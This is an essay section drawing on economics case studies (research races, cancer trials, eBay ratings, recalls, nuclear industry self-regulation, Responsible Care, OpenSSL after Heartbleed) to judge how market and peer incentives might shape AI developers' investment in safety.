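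Scientists rushed even though losing did them limited harm. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations. In a 2023 draft of that paper, they estimated that losing reduced a team's chance of publishing by only 2.6 percent. A race can therefore reduce care even when the runner-up keeps most of the reward, as the losing laboratories may in Gan's model.

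Hill and Stein found that about 75 percent of the quality gap disappeared when they replaced each structure with the best version that anyone later deposited. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that competitors had rushed.

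The main difference between protein structure research and AI development is that some AI failures can't be repaired. A poor protein structure wastes money and may delay a drug, but it doesn't destroy the laboratories that took more care. Some AI faults are similar, because the developer can fix them after release at a higher cost, but a catastrophe could be irreversible and destroy careful developers too.

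### Cancer treatments that take a long time to test

A company that develops a cancer drug usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year or two, but it may take more than a decade if most would survive. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. A private company funded the trial for advanced cancer, which took three years, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded the trial for early cancer, which took 18 years.

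Patents make long trials even less attractive. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for one when they invent a drug, not when they start selling it. A company that spends 15 of those years on testing has only five left to sell the drug without competition.

Budish and his colleagues compared the number of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials covered cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, which about 10 percent of patients survived for five years. About 6,000 trials covered cancers that had not spread, which about 70 percent of patients survived for five years. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 combinations, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

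The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) mentions two good reasons companies might have for this pattern. Patients may be more eager for treatments for deadlier cancers, and preventing cancer may be biologically harder. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations with leukaemias and lymphomas (cancers of the blood and lymph system). Regulators often approve drugs for these diseases based on blood counts and similar measures, so a trial can finish long before researchers know how long the patients will live.

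For leukaemias and lymphomas, a survival rate 10 points higher went with roughly a tenth more trials, while for other cancers it went with roughly a tenth fewer. If demand or biology explained the drop in other cancers, it should appear in blood cancers too. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This makes it less likely that blood cancers attracted more research just because they were easier to study.

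### How much private incentives explain

The public benefits from getting treatments sooner, so even a government that cared only about patients would sometimes choose a quick project over a slow one. A shortage of long trials is therefore not enough to show underinvestment. Budish and colleagues found that publicly funded trials also became less common as survival rose, but privately funded trials declined significantly more steeply. Only this extra decline is evidence that private incentives led companies to neglect long-term research.

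Their best-known estimate is that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth roughly $89 billion, because of long delays before drugs reach the market. This figure is the estimated benefit of shortening the delays, which would make research more attractive to public funders as well as companies, so the loss from private underinvestment alone is presumably smaller.

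Budish and colleagues also can't tell how much of the private shortfall comes from impatient companies and how much from patents, because either would produce the same pattern.

The statistician Chris Barker argues in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* that the registry Budish and colleagues used is a biased sample of cancer research because it covers only trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute. This matters most for the comparison of public and private funding. About half the records also lacked information on who paid, and around three-quarters of the rest listed public money. Budish and colleagues acknowledge that private funding may be underreported, but they see no reason for the underreporting to vary with patients' survival.

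Barker did not repeat Budish and colleagues' test on better data, so his criticism weakens their finding without overturning it. His own count of more than 14,000 industry trials in a larger federal registry shows the same neglect of prevention. Only 2.3 percent of those trials listed prevention as their main purpose, while 90.1 percent listed treatment. Barker also suggests that Budish and colleagues assumed each trial covers one disease, but they counted a trial once for every group of patients it admits.

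Research that would make a developer's later models safer has a similar delay between cost and benefit. But a company that publishes an alignment method for everyone to use gives up exclusive sales from the start, so lost patent time doesn't affect it. Only the part of the cancer result caused by impatience applies directly to AI developers, and nobody has measured its size.

The blood cancer result also suggests a remedy. Developers would have more reason to fund research on alignment methods if an early test reliably predicted whether those methods would work in more capable models. Doctors know that the blood measures predict survival, but a safety benchmark that mainly tracks general capability would attract money without predicting much about safety.

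### eBay sellers and their first bad rating

Buyers on eBay can leave a public rating after each sale. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers' ratings over time. On average, a seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. At those rates, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would have about 122 after four weeks of growth, or about 72 after four weeks of decline.

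Sellers' later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than their first but hurt sales much less. A seller with a damaged record therefore has less reason to protect it, which could explain why the complaints speed up. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller whom someone else has criticised.

Sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site. This fits the theory that owners take less care when they plan to leave. But Cabral and Hortacsu find that sellers with worse reputations are more likely to leave, so the negative ratings may instead have caused the departures.

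Customers are the weakest part of the comparison with AI. An eBay buyer can see a seller's record beside the item and buy much the same thing from another seller. A business that has built its software around one company's AI model has fewer alternatives and knows less about the model's safety.

### Leaving a bad name behind

The 2004 working-paper version of the eBay study raises the possibility that sellers with bad records leave and come back under a new identity. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, looked for similar behaviour among plumbing firms in Illinois and found that firms with worse complaint records were more likely to later change their names or go out of business.

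A plumbing firm can easily change its name because most households rarely need a plumber, and few remember which firm their neighbours complained about years ago. A company that trains leading AI models can't do this so easily. A small firm that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model is much more like a plumbing firm. McDevitt's result is therefore a better guide to the many companies that use AI models than to the few that train the largest ones.

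### Losses that spread to rivals

When one company's product fails, its rivals may win customers, or they may lose customers who now distrust the whole industry. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) measured the net effect by tracking the share prices of drug and car makers around recalls. The company that recalled a product lost far more value than the direct cost of the recall, such as repairing or destroying the goods, and its competitors lost value too.

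The competitors' losses are evidence of a collective reputation, though investors may also have expected regulators to impose stricter rules on everyone. The result for cars is disputed. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined it in 1988 and found little evidence that recalls seriously damaged the car makers or their rivals.

Even when an accident clearly costs a company money, the loss may be too small to make the company careful enough. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that a serious accident cost an airline about 1 percent of its share value on average, much less than the accident cost society.

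The car, drug and aircraft industries already had safety regulators and liability rules when these accidents happened, so investors had some idea of what a failure would cost. Investors have less experience with AI accidents. An AI accident could also affect rivals more, because people may reasonably suspect that other developers' models share the fault.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

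In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards, inspect plants and spread such lessons.

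The title of Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them, so each company had a selfish reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country.

The institute inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. It reveals each plant's grade to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, so a manager whose plant gets a poor grade is embarrassed in front of people whose opinion matters. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

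This pressure did not always work. Rees writes that the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years while its owner did little. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and senior managers left. According to Rees, peer pressure works partly because companies know the regulator can step in if it fails.

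Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer in the 1980s. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can credit the whole improvement to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

The nuclear companies had an advantage that AI developers lack. Most were local monopolies selling electricity at prices approved by state governments, so they could help another plant without losing customers.

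### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

The American chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In the late 1980s, the American industry's main trade association started Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt.

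King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that US law requires from industrial plants. Members improved more slowly than the others, and companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members.

King and Lenox did not assign companies to the programme, so membership itself may not have slowed members' progress in cutting pollution. Some companies may have joined because they expected to struggle with those cuts and wanted a better public image. But a programme that worked well should have given its members some visible advantage, and King and Lenox found none.

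The two industries had similar motives for cooperating but enforced their promises differently. In the period that King and Lenox studied, Responsible Care had no compulsory outside inspections, and the association did not publicly punish members that ignored the codes. A careless member could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

The comparison is a reason for caution about voluntary agreements in AI. The White House accord includes outside auditors, who would bring AI developers closer to the nuclear model than Responsible Care was in the 1990s. But audits have less effect if companies that do badly face no consequences. King and Lenox could measure Responsible Care's results only because the law required both members and non-members to report their pollution, and AI developers have no comparable shared measure of safety.

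### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that websites use to encrypt passwords, payments and other private data. By 2014, it protected a large share of the internet, including the services of some of the world's richest companies. Yet Steve Marquess, who ran the project's foundation, wrote that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. It earned more from contracts, but customers usually paid for features they needed rather than a general search for faults.

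In April 2014, researchers announced a flaw in OpenSSL called Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a short message to repeat and greatly overstate the message's length. The server did not check the length, so its reply also included up to 64 kilobytes of whatever else was in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

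Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports free software, persuaded companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook to fund important shared software. The founding companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. Some of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

Any of these companies could have paid both developers by itself, and each probably had enough at stake to justify the cost. Free-riding is one explanation for the delay. Another is that many users assumed such important software already had enough people checking it. The large users did do some checking, since a Google researcher was one of the people who found the flaw.

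OpenSSL closely resembles shared AI safety tools, such as free software for testing or monitoring models, because many companies can use the same code and a fault in it exposes them all. It is a weaker guide to alignment research, because programmers could fix OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug with a few lines of code once they knew about it, while nobody knows how much work an unsolved alignment problem will take to fix.

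The three cases differed in who checked the work and what happened to those who did too little:

| | Nuclear operators' institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s | OpenSSL before Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Regular inspections by outsiders and peers | Mostly companies' own reports | A few developers and volunteers |
| Sanctions | Poor grades, higher insurance costs, pressure on boards | No explicit ones | None for companies that used it without paying |
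| Outside regulation | A regulator could close a plant | Pollution laws, but no regulator enforced the codes | No regulator oversaw the project |

### How far the results apply to a few large developers

The table lists the mechanism each study supports and an assessment of how well the result applies to the companies that train the most capable models.

| Mechanism | Evidence | How far it carries over |
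|---|---|---|
| Competing to be first reduces care | Hill and Stein | Fairly well for rushed testing, but the size of the effect may differ |
| Delayed payoffs discourage research | Budish and colleagues | Partly, since patents may explain some of the effect |
| Customers punish failures they can see | Cabral and Hortacsu | Weakly where customers can't judge safety or switch easily |
| Firms escape bad records by changing names | McDevitt | Poorly for large developers, better for small firms that use their models |
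| One firm's failure hurts its rivals | Jarrell and Peltzman | Plausibly, though the evidence from cars is disputed |
| Peer pressure works when a regulator supports it | Rees | Only if governments can impose serious penalties |
| Voluntary codes fail without sanctions | King and Lenox | Fairly well, because careless AI companies could also benefit from a shared good name |
| Users underfund common software until it fails | OpenSSL | Well for shared tools, less well for basic research |

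Some of these remedies would be easier with only a few developers. A handful of companies can inspect one another more thoroughly than hundreds of chemical firms could, and each would receive a larger share of the benefit from a joint project. But one company's refusal also matters more in a small group. When one of 50 nuclear companies resists, the other 49 can still put pressure on it, whereas three leading AI developers may decide that cooperating without the fourth would put them at too great a disadvantage.

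The measured effects are also averages over many people or firms. Hill and Stein could estimate the effect of competition because thousands of scientists made similar choices, and unusually careful or careless ones had little influence on the result. With four or five AI developers, one chief executive who is much more cautious or reckless than average could change the outcome for the whole industry.
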